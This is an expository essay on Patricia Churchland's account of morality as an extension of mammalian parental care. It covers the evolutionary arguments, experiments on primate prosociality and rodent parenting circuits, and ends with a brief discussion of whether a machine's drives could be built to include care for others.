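# Care for offspring as the evolutionary origin of moral concern, and what it implies for machines

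## The claim that moral concern began as care for offspring

According to the extension account, concern for others evolved from brain systems that mammals inherited for keeping themselves fed, warm and safe. Natural selection modified these systems so that a mother also did the same for her young, and further changes in some species extended this care to mates, kin and allies. Human morality, on this account, developed from that wider care. The theory's best-known advocate is Patricia Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, whose work combines philosophy and brain science. She set it out in her book *Braintrust* (2011), restated it in a paper, *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values* (2015), and built on it in another book, *Conscience* (2019).

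### From "me" to "me and mine"

Churchland begins with a minimal idea of value. In her Gifford Lecture at Edinburgh, *Morality and the Mammalian Brain* (2010), she argued that the circuitry by which an animal looks after itself already embodies values "in the most elemental sense". An animal without it would starve or be eaten. Food and safety matter to the animal because its nervous system makes it pursue them, which doesn't require reflection or even much of a mind.

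That circuitry carries out homeostasis, which means keeping internal states, such as energy or temperature, within the range the organism needs to function. Each regulated state has a set point, the value toward which regulation moves it. The set point for human body temperature is near 37°C, and people shiver when they cool below it and sweat when they warm above it. Infection can raise the set point, so a patient with a temperature of 38°C may shiver and ask for another blanket. Some corrections require behaviour as well as physiological changes, and motives prompt that behaviour. In *A Platform for Morality*, Churchland (2010) lists pain, hunger, thirst and fear among the motives by which vertebrate brains keep temperature, glucose and carbon dioxide in range, with the pleasures of food, water and safety as their counterparts.

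Much of this regulation depends on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. (Churchland's article counts it as part of the brain stem, but anatomists usually place it just above, in the forebrain.) The hypothalamus also makes oxytocin and vasopressin, two short chains of nine amino acids, or peptides, that differ at only two positions. As hormones in the body, oxytocin drives the contractions of labour and the release of milk, while vasopressin makes the kidneys retain water. In the brain, both act as signalling molecules and affect only neurons with a matching receptor, so their effects depend as much on where the receptors are as on how much of the peptide is present. Churchland says that oxytocin dampens fear and stress, and more tentatively links vasopressin to the aggressive side of care, such as defending the young.

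So one small region helps to control thirst, hunger and body heat, and also supplies the two molecules that Churchland considers central to social bonding. This makes the idea of an extension attractive but doesn't establish it, since neighbouring systems in the brain can have little to do with each other.

Churchland's account of this widening starts with food. Warm-blooded animals appeared some 250 million years ago and could forage at night, when their cold-blooded competitors were sluggish, but gram for gram they had to eat about ten times as much. Churchland supposes that this need for food favored learning, that a brain built for learning has to do much of its growing after birth, and that an infant with such a brain is helpless. Some adult had to feed and guard it, and the mother was at hand. In a 2016 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Churchland described the solution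 as a modification of self-survival mechanisms by which "the ambit of me extended to me-and-mine". Mothers came to feel pain when separated from their young and pleasure when reunited with them.

Every step here is an inference about animals whose brains nobody can examine. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll about *Conscience*, Churchland said only that researchers are "pretty sure" that evolution repurposed the wiring for self-care, which is about as strong a claim as the comparative evidence allows. The contrast with reptiles is also less sharp than she sometimes suggests. In *Why Mammalian Brains are Geared Toward Kindness*, Churchland (2019) finds no hint among reptiles of the impulse to sacrifice oneself for others, but she granted to Carroll that alligators do care for their young to some extent, and left open whether they evolved this separately.

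### Attachment and care

Churchland treats attachment as the link between care for offspring and morality. In the introduction to *Conscience*, part of which *The Scientist* printed as *Book Excerpt from Conscience*, she summarises her view as "attachment begets caring, and caring begets morality". The meaning of this claim depends on whether "attachment" is used strictly or loosely. In the strict sense, it is a lasting, selective bond with a particular individual, which is how Berendzen (2023), in *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis*, characterises enduring human attachments. In the loose sense, it is any strong attraction to infants that keeps a mother near them until weaning.

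Rat mothers care a great deal for pups but do not bond with particular ones, so they have attachment only in the loose sense. According to Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, a rat that has recently given birth will look after another mother's pups. Pups that young cannot move between nests, so mothers in the wild never need to tell their own from others. Lambs, by contrast, join a large herd and can wander from ewe to ewe, and ewes bond selectively. If attachment means a selective bond, it cannot be what begets caring in rats. Much of the laboratory evidence on parental care comes from rats and mice, so the claim that attachment begets caring is safer if it uses the loose sense.

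Churchland thinks caring is only one of four brain processes that morality depends on, along with learning local practices, recognising other people's states of mind and solving social problems. In the 2016 talk she stressed that the neurobiology explains "the platform, and only the platform". It does not identify the right rules, which people still have to work out through negotiation and good sense.

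### Why care evolved and how it works

Biologists distinguish proximate explanations, which describe the mechanism that produces a behaviour now, from ultimate explanations, which describe why selection favoured it. Both can be correct at once, and neither can replace the other. For example, the proximate explanation for why a mother rat carries a stray pup back to the nest is that the pup's cries and smell act on circuits prepared by the hormones of pregnancy and birth. The ultimate explanation is that females who retrieved their pups left more surviving descendants than females who did not.

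Churchland needs both an ultimate explanation of why caring evolved and a proximate explanation of how the brain produces it. In *A Platform for Morality* she assumes that caring for others must serve the fitness of the animals that do it, credits evolutionary biologists with models of how it could, and says that science had only begun to understand the brain mechanism. The most important of those models, Hamilton's rule, compares the carer's reproductive loss with the benefit to its relatives, and is wholly an ultimate explanation.

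Why selection favored parental care is a separate question from what motivates a parent. People often confuse the two, concluding that because care evolved by spreading the parent's genes, parents care only for the sake of their genes and are therefore selfish. Other-regarding concern is a motive whose object is another's welfare, whatever its evolutionary or mechanical origin. A rat with no views about genes can still want its pups to be warm, as far as it wants anything. Likewise, showing that a mother's concern is real doesn't explain why selection kept it.

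### Where the idea came from

Most parts of this claim are old. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that morality rests on sentiment and that reason alone moves nobody to act. He also noticed that affection weakens by degrees from one's children to nephews, cousins and then strangers. Any theory that derives morality from family feeling has to explain how people overcome this partiality.

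In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed far enough. He suggested that pleasure in company is probably an extension of the affection between parents and young. He attributed parental affection itself to natural selection but admitted that he did not know the steps by which it evolved.

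Two twentieth-century neuroscientists looked for those steps in the brain. Paul MacLean held that three behaviors set mammals apart from reptiles: nursing, calls that keep mother and young in contact, and play. He tied all three to the cingulate cortex, a fold on the inner face of each hemisphere. Comparative anatomists have since rejected his wider scheme, in which a mammalian brain sits as a new layer over a reptilian one, but his observation about family life still holds. Jaak Panksepp, who stimulated animals' brains electrically and tracked the effects of drugs, argued for seven basic emotional systems, whose names he wrote in capitals. CARE produces nurturing, while PANIC produces the distress of separation and, Panksepp thought, evolved from an older system for physical pain. Churchland's 2015 paper cites his work on the pain of social loss.

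Churchland connected this tradition to both homeostasis and moral philosophy. Darwin started from parental affection, which she traces back to the regulation of one's own body. She also proposes a specific mechanism. The main hypothesis of *Braintrust*, as quoted by Integral World, is that "morality originates in the neurobiology of attachment and bonding", and she says this hypothesis depends on the oxytocin-vasopressin network being modifiable, so that care can extend beyond the litter. She told Carroll that research on voles, small rodents whose species differ in whether mates stay together, persuaded her that such a biological explanation was possible. Her version is easier to test than Darwin's because it names specific molecules, but part of it would fail if oxytocin turned out to do less in humans than in voles, a finding that would not affect Darwin's claim.

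### Three things "extension" could mean

Churchland describes the change from "me" to "mine" in several ways, and her phrasings support three different claims.

One is that care for the young reuses the neurons and molecules that served self-care. This is the natural reading of her remark to Carroll that the wiring for self-care was "modified and repurposed". Reuse could mean that parental circuits descend from self-care circuits, or that the two still overlap today. Two of the tiny bones in the mammalian middle ear descend from bones of the reptilian jaw, but they now serve hearing and play no part in chewing. Parental circuits might likewise descend from feeding circuits and play no part in feeding today. To show that the circuits still overlap, an experimenter would have to find neurons that work in both self-care and parental care, and show that silencing them impairs both.

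Another claim is that the infant's state feeds into the parent's own distress and relief. In *Neurophilosophy and Moral Values*, Churchland imagines being a mother rat whose sense of self has stretched to cover her babies, so that their hunger and cold are painful to her. Computational models of motivation can make this exact. They define a drive, a number that measures how far an animal's internal states are from their set points. In homeostatic coupling, another's departure from its set point counts as part of one's own drive or distress, and a coupling weight sets how much it counts. A mother with a weight of 0 is indifferent to a pup's chill, while a weight of 1 makes it matter to her as much as her own.

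If coupling is right, a parent's distress should rise and fall with the infant's need. But a mother can't sense her pup's need directly. She relies on signs such as cries, smells and cold skin, so silencing the cry by other means, or walking out of earshot, might relieve her as much as feeding the pup would. Whether parents do these things when they are easy is therefore evidence about whether they are motivated to meet the infant's need or to relieve their own distress.

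The remaining possibility is that parental care is a new drive that exists alongside self-care and competes with it. In the 2016 talk, Churchland draws a parallel between the rat's concern for her own food and safety and her concern for that of her pups, and she reminded Carroll that self-care does not go away when an animal becomes a mother. On this reading, the parental drive has its own triggers and satisfactions and is not an extension of self-care to the pups. A hungry mother has to choose between leaving the nest to eat and staying to keep the pups warm. Panksepp's CARE fits this reading most easily because it is a separate system. If the reading is right, experimenters should be able to strengthen or abolish the parental drive without affecting hunger.

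All three claims could be true together: selection could have built a separate parental drive out of old parts and connected it to signs of the infant's distress. Some could also be true without the others, and reuse is by far the weakest claim. Selection nearly always works on what is already there, so finding old molecules in a new circuit is close to what any evolutionary theory of parental care would predict. That finding would not show that caring for another is an enlarged form of caring for oneself. Churchland's idea of a widened "me" requires at least coupling, and she qualifies the idea herself. "My brain knows these others are not me", she said in 2016, adding that their plight still moves her if she is attached to them.

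### The claims to be tested

The whole argument, from mammalian mothers to machines, runs through five claims:

1. Selection favoured care for offspring in the ancestors of mammals and later, in some species, care for mates, kin and allies.
2. Mammalian brains produce parental care through modified self-care systems, in at least one of the three senses above.
3. Care for mates, companions and strangers draws on those same systems and did not arise separately.
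4. Care of this kind, together with learning and reasoning, gives rise to moral norms, including norms that protect people to whom nobody in particular is attached.
5. A machine that regulates its own internal states could come to care about others by a comparable route, or its designers could build the link in.

The first claim could be true and the second false, because selection favors care whatever circuit produces it. If the first two are true but the third is false, parental care would be one source of moral concern among several. The fifth depends less on history than it seems to, because an engineer can copy a mechanism without knowing how it evolved, but the engineer does need to know which mechanism to copy. If it is reuse, a designer has almost nothing to work with. If it is coupling, the designer might build another's shortfall into the machine's own drive, and if it is a rival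 drive, the designer might add a separate objective and a way to settle conflicts between that objective and the machine's own drive. Churchland has given at least one reason for caution about reproducing any of this in a machine. When Carroll asked her about uploading minds to computers, she doubted that anyone could do it at this stage, and pointed to how much human bonding depends on oxytocin, vasopressin and the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids. But copying a human mind is harder than building a machine that cares, so her doubt about the first may not apply to the second.

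## Why natural selection favoured care for offspring and kin

In Churchland's ecological argument, warm blood led to a greater need for food, then to learning, and finally to helpless infants that need a carer. The sequence is plausible for mammals, but some of the causes and effects may be reversed, and many animals care for their young without having gone through it.

### From warm blood to helpless young

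The best-supported step in Churchland's argument is that warm-blooded animals need more food. Clavijo-Baque and Bozinovic (2012), in *Testing the Fitness Consequences of the Thermoregulatory and Parental Care Models*, put their resting metabolism at nearly 20 times that of reptiles of similar size, so Churchland's figure of ten times the food is, if anything, low. The ratio depends a good deal on how warm the reptile is. It is much less clear why selection favoured such a high metabolism. Some biologists think it favoured stamina, others the ability to stay warm at night or in cold places. Paweł Koteja, a Polish biologist, proposed that parents who worked harder at feeding their young left more survivors, and that a higher metabolism came with the extra work. On his view, care came before warm blood, the reverse of Churchland's order.

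Clavijo-Baque and Bozinovic tried to separate some of these explanations using data on 17 rodent populations. Maximum metabolic rate was the best predictor of how fast a population could grow, which favours the explanation based on keeping warm, though it accounted for only 18% of the variation. Resting metabolic rate, the trait that matters in Koteja's explanation, was a worse predictor, which counts slightly against it. But all 17 populations were already warm-blooded and nursed their young, so they are a poor guide to ancestors that were not warm-blooded and did not nurse.

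The step from food to learning also has some support. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels*, warm-blooded animals have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size, and probably need them to find the extra energy their bodies use. The step from learning to helpless infants is weaker. Newborn rats are blind and naked, while most newborn monkeys have open eyes and can soon move about, yet rats are not considered better learners. Monkeys depend on their mothers for a long time, so Churchland could base her argument on slow growth instead of helplessness at birth.

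Human infants have only about 30% of their adult brain mass at birth, against 40% in chimpanzees, so they might seem to fit her argument best. But Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, doubt that selection favoured early birth for the sake of learning. They reason that if more time outside the womb helped the brain, premature babies might benefit, but these babies don't. In a Danish study of 1.2 million children, those born prematurely had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after the researchers corrected for illness and family background. This evidence is suggestive at best, because premature babies lack the adaptations that would have evolved alongside routinely earlier birth.

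Their other, stronger argument is that human infants could not have become more helpless before mothers had help, because the more helpless infants would have died. The same reasoning applies to the earliest mammals, because an infant that can't feed itself dies if its mother has no tendency to feed it. Some care therefore had to exist before helplessness could evolve, after which each could have increased the other. Churchland's sequence works better as a feedback loop, but this doesn't explain how care began.

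### Care in other animals

Birds are good evidence for the general idea because they evolved warm blood separately from mammals, and nearly all of them care for their young, usually with both parents helping. Megapodes, a family of ground birds from Australasia, are one exception. They bury their eggs in warm mounds or soil, and the chicks dig themselves out and live alone from the first day.

Fish and insects that care for their young are a bigger problem for anyone who thinks the full sequence is necessary. A male stickleback guards his eggs and fans water over them. Burying beetles feed regurgitated carrion to their larvae, which beg for it. Some lizards provide care too. *Testing Cost-Benefit Models of Parental Care Evolution Using Lizard Populations* compares populations of one species in which mothers either do or don't provide care, and concludes that care is more likely to evolve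 where it raises the share of eggs that hatch. None of these animals has warm blood or a mammal's capacity for learning. The ecological argument may still explain why care became universal and so intense among mammalian mothers.

Warm-bloodedness does not explain why the mother, rather than the father, provides care. In roughly nine out of ten mammal species the father gives his young no direct care, although he is also warm-blooded and the young need food. Part of the answer is that the mother was at hand, as Churchland remarks, and that she produces milk. The rest depends on what each parent loses and gains by providing care.

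### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours costly help to a relative. A gene that causes its carrier to help will spread if

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose over its lifetime by helping, and B is the number of extra offspring the recipient can expect to have. Relatedness, r, is the degree to which the two share genes by descent beyond the population average. The average is the baseline because any two members of a species share most of their genes, and help spreads a gene only if the recipient is more likely than a random member of the population to carry a copy. The value of r is one half for a parent and child or for full siblings, and one eighth for first cousins.

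Suppose an animal gives up food, which lowers its own expected number of offspring by 0.2 and raises a hungry infant's by 1. If the infant is the animal's own or its full sibling, relatedness times benefit (rB) is 0.5, which is more than 0.2, so selection favours giving. If the infant is a cousin, rB is only 0.125, so selection opposes giving. Selection would favour feeding a cousin only if the food raised the cousin's expected number of offspring by more than 1.6.

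Offspring and full siblings have the same relatedness (r), so r can't explain why animals care for offspring so much more often. The difference lies in the benefit to the recipient (B) and the cost to the carer (C). An adult sister who can forage for herself might gain only 0.3 from the same food, which makes rB 0.15, less than C. Fathers can also have a lower r than mothers to the infants around them. A male who has sired only three in ten of the infants near him has an average relatedness to them of 0.15, and time spent on them may also lose him other matings, which would raise C.

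As an ultimate explanation, the rule would hold even for plants, which have no motives at all.

### How animals recognise their young

Animals cannot measure relatedness (r), so selection has produced care that responds to cues that usually accompanied it in the conditions where the species evolved, such as a smell learned at birth, a place in the nest, or a begging call. How carefully parents distinguish their own young from others depends on how often they would otherwise have fed the wrong ones.

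A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within a few hours of the birth and butts away any other lamb that tries to suckle. To get her to accept an orphan, shepherds dress it in the skin of her own dead lamb. Dogs and sows are much less particular. A dog with a litter will often accept strange puppies, and sometimes kittens, and farmers routinely move newborn piglets from one litter to another. A wild sow leaves her group to give birth in a nest of her own, so for the first days the piglets beside her are almost certainly hers, and she needs no cue beyond their being in the nest.

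Cuckoos exploit the cues that prompt parents to care for their young. Reed warblers throw out some odd-looking eggs but keep feeding a cuckoo chick far bigger than they are. In 1998 Nick Davies and colleagues found that a single cuckoo chick begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood of warblers. When they put a lone blackbird chick in a warbler's nest and played cuckoo calls beside it, the warblers brought it more food.

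The warbler's care still feeds a hungry chick, so it is a mistake only in terms of gene copies. Broad cues help the extension account because they let care reach unrelated animals before selection has favoured caring for them, though that care may not last. In *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees*, Boesch, Bolé and colleagues (2010) reported 18 cases in which chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast adopted orphans from their group, at a heavy burden to themselves. The number of cases alone can't establish whether these adoptions were misfires, help to kin or a way to gain future allies.

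### Care with conditions

Care that evolved under Hamilton's rule should stop when it no longer satisfies the rule, and parent and infant should disagree about when that is. The American biologist Robert Trivers worked this out in 1974. Suppose another month of milk gives an infant 1 more expected offspring but, by delaying the next birth, leaves its future full sibling with 1.5 fewer. The mother is equally related to both, so selection on her favours weaning once the sibling's loss exceeds the infant's gain, as it already does here. Selection on the infant weights the sibling's loss by half, to 0.75, which is less than the infant's gain, so it favours more milk. Mother and infant agree on weaning only when the sibling's loss exceeds 2, or 4 if the next infant will have a different father.

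We would expect weaning tantrums from this. van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, describe a quieter case in common marmosets, small South American monkeys. Adults keep offering food to the young when it is hard to extract from a puzzle box, but stop when the young could easily get it themselves. As the young grow up, sharing declines because the parents refuse, even though the young still beg.

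Parents may also withdraw care altogether. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances, above all on whether she can expect help. Parents in eighteenth-century Europe left huge numbers of infants at foundling homes, and a large share of those infants died. Hrdy attributed abandonment mainly to poverty and isolation and saw no need to assume that the mothers were abnormal. Help makes the infant more likely to survive, which raises B, and reduces the burden on the mother, which lowers C. Burkart and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that marmoset mothers also adjust their care to the help they seem likely to get.

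This complicates Churchland's "me and mine", because a mother must regulate her own body for as long as she lives, but her care for an infant can depend on its prospects and on who else is around.

### Shared care and generosity

Human mothers have help raising their children, while other great ape mothers raise their infants almost alone. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, fathers, grandparents and others provide on average about half of human childcare after early infancy. Biologists call such a system cooperative breeding, and care by anyone other than the parents alloparenting. In her later book *Mothers and Others* (2009), Hrdy proposed that cooperative breeding made our ancestors unusually ready to help and unusually interested in one another's states of mind.

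Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested part of this proposal on 24 groups from 15 primate species. They placed food on a sliding board outside each cage. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of its groupmates, but it couldn't get the food itself because the handle was too far away and the board slid back on release. The researchers ran five sessions of 70 trials with food, alternating with sessions without food. They scored how often food reached a groupmate in the last two food sessions, when the animals had had ample time to learn that pulling got them nothing. Where giving continued, the team blocked the recipients' access to check whether the donors would pull anyway.

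Species differed enormously in how often they gave food to others. Lion tamarins, relatives of the marmosets, delivered food in 98.6% of trials in their last session, while lion-tailed macaques delivered none in their last two. The extent of care by animals other than the mother predicted these differences far better than anything else the team measured. The team compared explanations using AICc, a standard score that weighs a model's fit against its complexity. A gap of more than about 10 usually rules out the worse model. Among the non-human species, pair bonds scored 16 points worse than care by non-mothers, social tolerance 18.4, brain size 19.9 and cooperative hunting 23.6. Three groups of Zurich kindergarten children, added afterwards, fell within 0.85 standard deviations of the line relating care to giving in the other primates.

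Those gaps are less decisive than they look because the sample is thin. Eleven of the 15 species were represented by a single group. Besides humans, the only cooperative breeders were marmosets and tamarins, a limitation that *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* stresses. These monkeys all belong to one family and probably inherited shared care from one ancestor. Statistical corrections for common descent help, but they can't add independent origins of shared care to the sample.

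Later tests confirmed the worry that a single group is an unreliable basis for a species score. A captive group of Japanese macaques had scored 0%. Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues (2023), in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, ran a similar test on a semi-free-ranging group of more than 170, of whom 25 took part. Nine of these met the criteria for giving deliberately, and on the strictest count food reached another macaque in 68.8% of trials. Japanese macaques are strongly hierarchical and do not breed cooperatively. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) found that chimpanzees would give up resources for groupmates, but how much they gave depended on the group.

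The evidence from parrots is inconclusive. In *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025) tested four species, again with one group each. Eclectus parrots, the only cooperative breeders among them, delivered food in 98% of the final trials, but blue-headed macaws, which breed in pairs, reached 94.3%. The eclectus group had only five birds, and two of them had learned to hurry the experiment along to the trials in which they could feed themselves.

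On this evidence, shared infant care is probably one way that generosity among adults evolved, and in some species it evolved another way. The hypothesis may be better at explaining how humans could evolve such large brains. Large brains slow growth and lengthen the gap between births. Burkart and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that an ape species whose mothers raised infants without help would die out if its brain grew beyond about 665 cubic centimetres. Modern women's brains average 1,213. Helpers allow mothers to wean earlier and give birth more often, so extensive shared care probably came before the largest brains. Churchland argues that brains that learn created the need for care, but in humans care also seems to have made the larger brain possible.

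### Parental care as the root of obligation

van Schaik and colleagues go further than Hrdy and trace morality itself to parental care. They define two minimal ingredients. Minimal morality is a felt obligation to help, which an observer sees as a motivation. Minimal normativity is an expectation about how another should behave, together with a negative reaction when the other falls short.

They find both motives and expectations in the bond between parent and young. A parent that leaves the nest to forage has to come back without a cry to prompt it, so its motivation can't be just a reflex to signs of need. Because parent and offspring disagree about how much care is due, each also reacts when the other departs from what it expects. They argue that selection then reused these motives and expectations for bonds between adults, first with kin, because their interests already overlap, and later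 with mates and unrelated friends. In humans, language helped extend them to whole groups.

The definitions are a problem because they require so little. If "obligation" just means a motivation to help, then finding it in parents is no surprise. A weaning tantrum may likewise be plain frustration, like an animal's response to an empty feeder. Some evidence suggests that apes can expect something more specific of a partner. In 2017 Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees refused poor food more often when a person handed it out than when a machine did. Van Schaik and colleagues interpret this as disappointment in someone the animal has a bond with. The theory needs a comparable test on infants at weaning, but nobody seems to have run one.

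Studies of exchange among primates have been offered as evidence that the parental care system was reused in other relationships. Animals returned favours in about 73% of studies involving grooming but only 38% of those using tokens. Grooming involves touch, as infant care does, so it might engage the parental system where a token would not. However, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and it might arise because monkeys are more used to exchanging grooming than tokens.

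### Reciprocity and mutual dependence

Concern for non-kin could have evolved for reasons unrelated to infants. Trivers proposed in 1971 that natural selection favours helping if the recipient is likely enough to return the favour. If w is the chance of an equal return, the condition is wB > C. With the numbers used above, selection favours helping an unrelated companion when the chance of an equal return exceeds one in five. Animals that evolved to help on these terms should keep some track of who has returned their help and stop helping those who haven't.

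Natural selection can favour help that is never repaid when animals depend on one another. An animal that relies on a companion for warning calls, defence or help in raising young gains whenever that companion thrives. The British biologist Gilbert Roberts wrote the condition for helping as sB > C, where B is the recipient's gain, C is the helper's loss, and s is the helper's stake in the recipient, meaning how much its own prospects rise with the recipient's. An ally in trouble is therefore worth helping even if it can never return the favour, as long as it remains useful and hard to replace.

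The feeding experiments fit dependence somewhat better than strict exchange. The nine generous macaques gave food an average of about 19 times each and received it about 4 times, although the recipients may have repaid them in grooming or support. The parrots gave more to birds they preened and fed in daily life, and more to non-relatives than to relatives, which is hard to explain directly by kin selection. But the animals were in small captive groups and had little choice of partner.

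Van Schaik and colleagues treat dependence as compatible with the parental theory. They use dependence to explain why selection favoured concern for companions, and parental care to explain where the motive came from. The two could still be separate sources of concern if bonds between adults rely on brain systems that parenting does not use.

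## How the mammalian brain produces parental care

Neuroscientists have traced much of the circuit for parental care in rats and mice, mostly by silencing or stimulating small groups of neurons and watching how the animal treats pups. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, review this work and conclude that mothers, fathers, juveniles and childless adults share a basic circuit, which hormones and experience adjust. If so, care by helpers did not require a new circuit, which makes its evolution easier to understand. It is less clear how far this holds outside rodents, because few researchers have compared species in which the mother cares alone with species in which fathers or helpers join in.

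### How pregnancy prepares a mother

A female mouse that has never been pregnant usually either ignores strange pups or looks after them. By the end of pregnancy, she already cares for pups as thoroughly as a mother does. Oestradiol and progesterone, hormones from the ovaries and placenta, drive much of this change. Both rise during pregnancy and drop sharply at birth, and their timing matters as well as their amount. In rats without ovaries, oestradiol brought on care sooner, and a smaller dose was enough after 4 to 10 days of progesterone.

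These hormones act on the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a region at the front of the hypothalamus central to parental behaviour in mammals. In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari and colleagues (2023) deleted the receptor for one hormone or the other from a single type of MPOA neuron. The mice never showed the usual increase in care during pregnancy, and they remained poor carers. In normal mice, oestradiol makes these neurons quieter at rest but easier to excite, while progesterone makes them grow new sites for receiving input. As a result, the neurons fire less in general but respond more strongly to pups.

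Prolactin, the hormone that maintains milk production, also acts on the MPOA. Mice that lack prolactin receptors there still make milk but do not look after their pups, so being able to feed her young does not by itself motivate a mother to care for them.

Oxytocin matters less to parental care than is often thought. Infusing it into the brains of rats and sheep brings on maternal behaviour sooner, and blocking it delays that behaviour. But mice born without oxytocin or its receptor are slow to start caring for pups and then do so almost normally, although the mothers cannot release their milk. These mice may have compensated for the absence as they developed, so they could understate oxytocin's usual role. Even so, Churchland's hypothesis relies heavily on oxytocin and vasopressin, and in mice oxytocin seems to help start care more than sustain it.

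Rats can develop maternal behaviour without pregnancy. If experimenters keep putting pups in with a virgin rat, she begins to retrieve and lick them, even if she has no ovaries or pituitary gland. Biologists call this sensitisation, and its effects can last for weeks or months.

The preprint *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (Logeman, Horvath and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of neurons near the MPOA that seems to be active only in nursing mothers. But virgin females cared for pups more when the team stimulated these neurons, so the connections were already in place before motherhood.

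### How a mother notices her pups

A pup outside the nest soon gets cold and calls at pitches too high for humans to hear. Its mother finds it by sound and smell, and once she reaches it, she also relies on touch and chemicals she picks up by contact. Losing one sense has little effect on her care, but losing two or more impairs it badly.

Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin Enables Maternal Behavior by Balancing Cortical Inhibition*, studied how females come to respond to these calls. Retrieving pups depended on the left auditory cortex but not the right, and the left also had more oxytocin receptors. In mothers, a call triggered excitation and inhibition in the left auditory cortex that were closely matched in timing, which keeps a neuron's response precise. In females with no experience of pups, the two were poorly matched. When the team paired calls with oxytocin, the inhibition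 came to match the excitation and the neurons responded more strongly to the calls. Oxytocin in the left auditory cortex also made females start retrieving pups sooner.

Oxytocin made the mice better at hearing pups' calls, but this doesn't show that it made them care more about what they heard. Still, a mouse that can't pick out the calls will rarely act on them. Signals from the calls also reach oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus through a relay in the thalamus, so a calling pup can prompt the release of the peptide that makes its mother's hearing more sensitive to calls.

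Ioana Carcea and colleagues reported in 2021 that virgins also learn to retrieve pups partly by watching mothers, who herd them towards the nest. Oxytocin neurons were active while the virgins watched, and they received signals from a visual area of the midbrain. Jamieson and Kohl describe a later preprint in which mice became more parental after seeing videos of adults that were not looking after pups, so what looks like imitation may have another cause. Perhaps the sight of other mice is arousing, and arousal brings out behaviour that the circuit could already produce.

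### The medial preoptic area

Signals from several senses converge on the medial preoptic area (MPOA). When experimenters destroy it in mother rats, the rats stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although they have no obvious trouble moving or perceiving. Damage to the MPOA also disrupts care in mice, sheep and marmosets. Stimulating the region electrically or applying hormones to it can make virgin females and even males behave rather like mothers.

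The MPOA contains many kinds of neuron. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) looked for the ones that are active during parenting. In both sexes, many of these made galanin, a small signalling peptide. A different set of neurons was active during mating. When the team killed the galanin neurons, parental care dropped sharply. They also used optogenetics in virgin males, giving the galanin neurons a light-sensitive protein and switching them on with light from an optical fibre. The males stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead.

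Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, then sorted the galanin neurons by where their fibres go. The population as a whole was active during every part of parenting, but each group was tuned to a particular part. Stimulating the fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that organises instinctive actions, made mice groom pups more. Stimulating the fibres to the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, made mice cross a barrier more often to reach pups but did not change how they treated the pups. Stimulating the fibres to the medial amygdala, which processes the smells of other animals, reduced the mice's interest in other adults. According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the team found no dramatic differences between males and females in how the circuit is wired.

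Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area make an animal seek out pups, work to reach them, treat them appropriately and lose interest in other company. This fits the idea that care is a drive of its own, organising behaviour around pups much as hunger organises it around food. But the brain doesn't fully separate parenting from other functions. Most of these neurons also carry oestrogen receptors, and the larger population of neurons with those receptors takes part in mating and in torpor, a cold, dormant state that mice enter to save energy.

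### Reward, nursing and defence

Looking after pups takes a mother's time and energy, but she finds them rewarding. Female rats will press a lever to get to pups, and in some experiments they have pressed more for pups than for cocaine. Dopamine is heavily involved. Rats with depleted dopamine respond less to their pups and retrieve them poorly. In virgin mice learning to retrieve, the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area were most active on contact with a pup, and their activity declined as the mice improved. Inhibiting these neurons at the moment of contact made the mice worse at retrieving later. In human mothers, dopamine-rich reward regions of the brain also respond to babies, often more strongly to their own.

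Parental care clearly reuses the brain's dopamine system, but this is weak evidence that it is an extension of self-care, because the same system helps animals learn to pursue almost anything. If rats learned to press a lever for pups through the same pathways they use to learn to press one for food, that would not show that they feel the pups' hunger.

The medial preoptic area (MPOA) sends signals to the midbrain, which organises the movements of parental care. In nursing rats, damage towards the back of the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, disrupts the mother's arched nursing posture and alters her attacks on intruders, while damage further forward disrupts her retrieval of pups.

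Defence of the litter uses a partly separate circuit. During nursing, prolactin and oxytocin make a normally silent group of hypothalamic neurons excitable, and a mother then attacks strangers at the expense of retrieving or feeding her pups. Threatened mouse mothers also tend to run to an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing. Churchland tentatively links vasopressin to defence, and blocking its receptors in rats does reduce maternal aggression, but it also reduces gentler care.

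### Why the same mouse may attack a pup

Most virgin male mice attack pups. Wu and colleagues found that males with a genetic fault in the vomeronasal system, which detects chemicals on contact, cared for pups instead of attacking them. Virgin males therefore already have the circuit for care, but the smell or taste of pups normally suppresses it.

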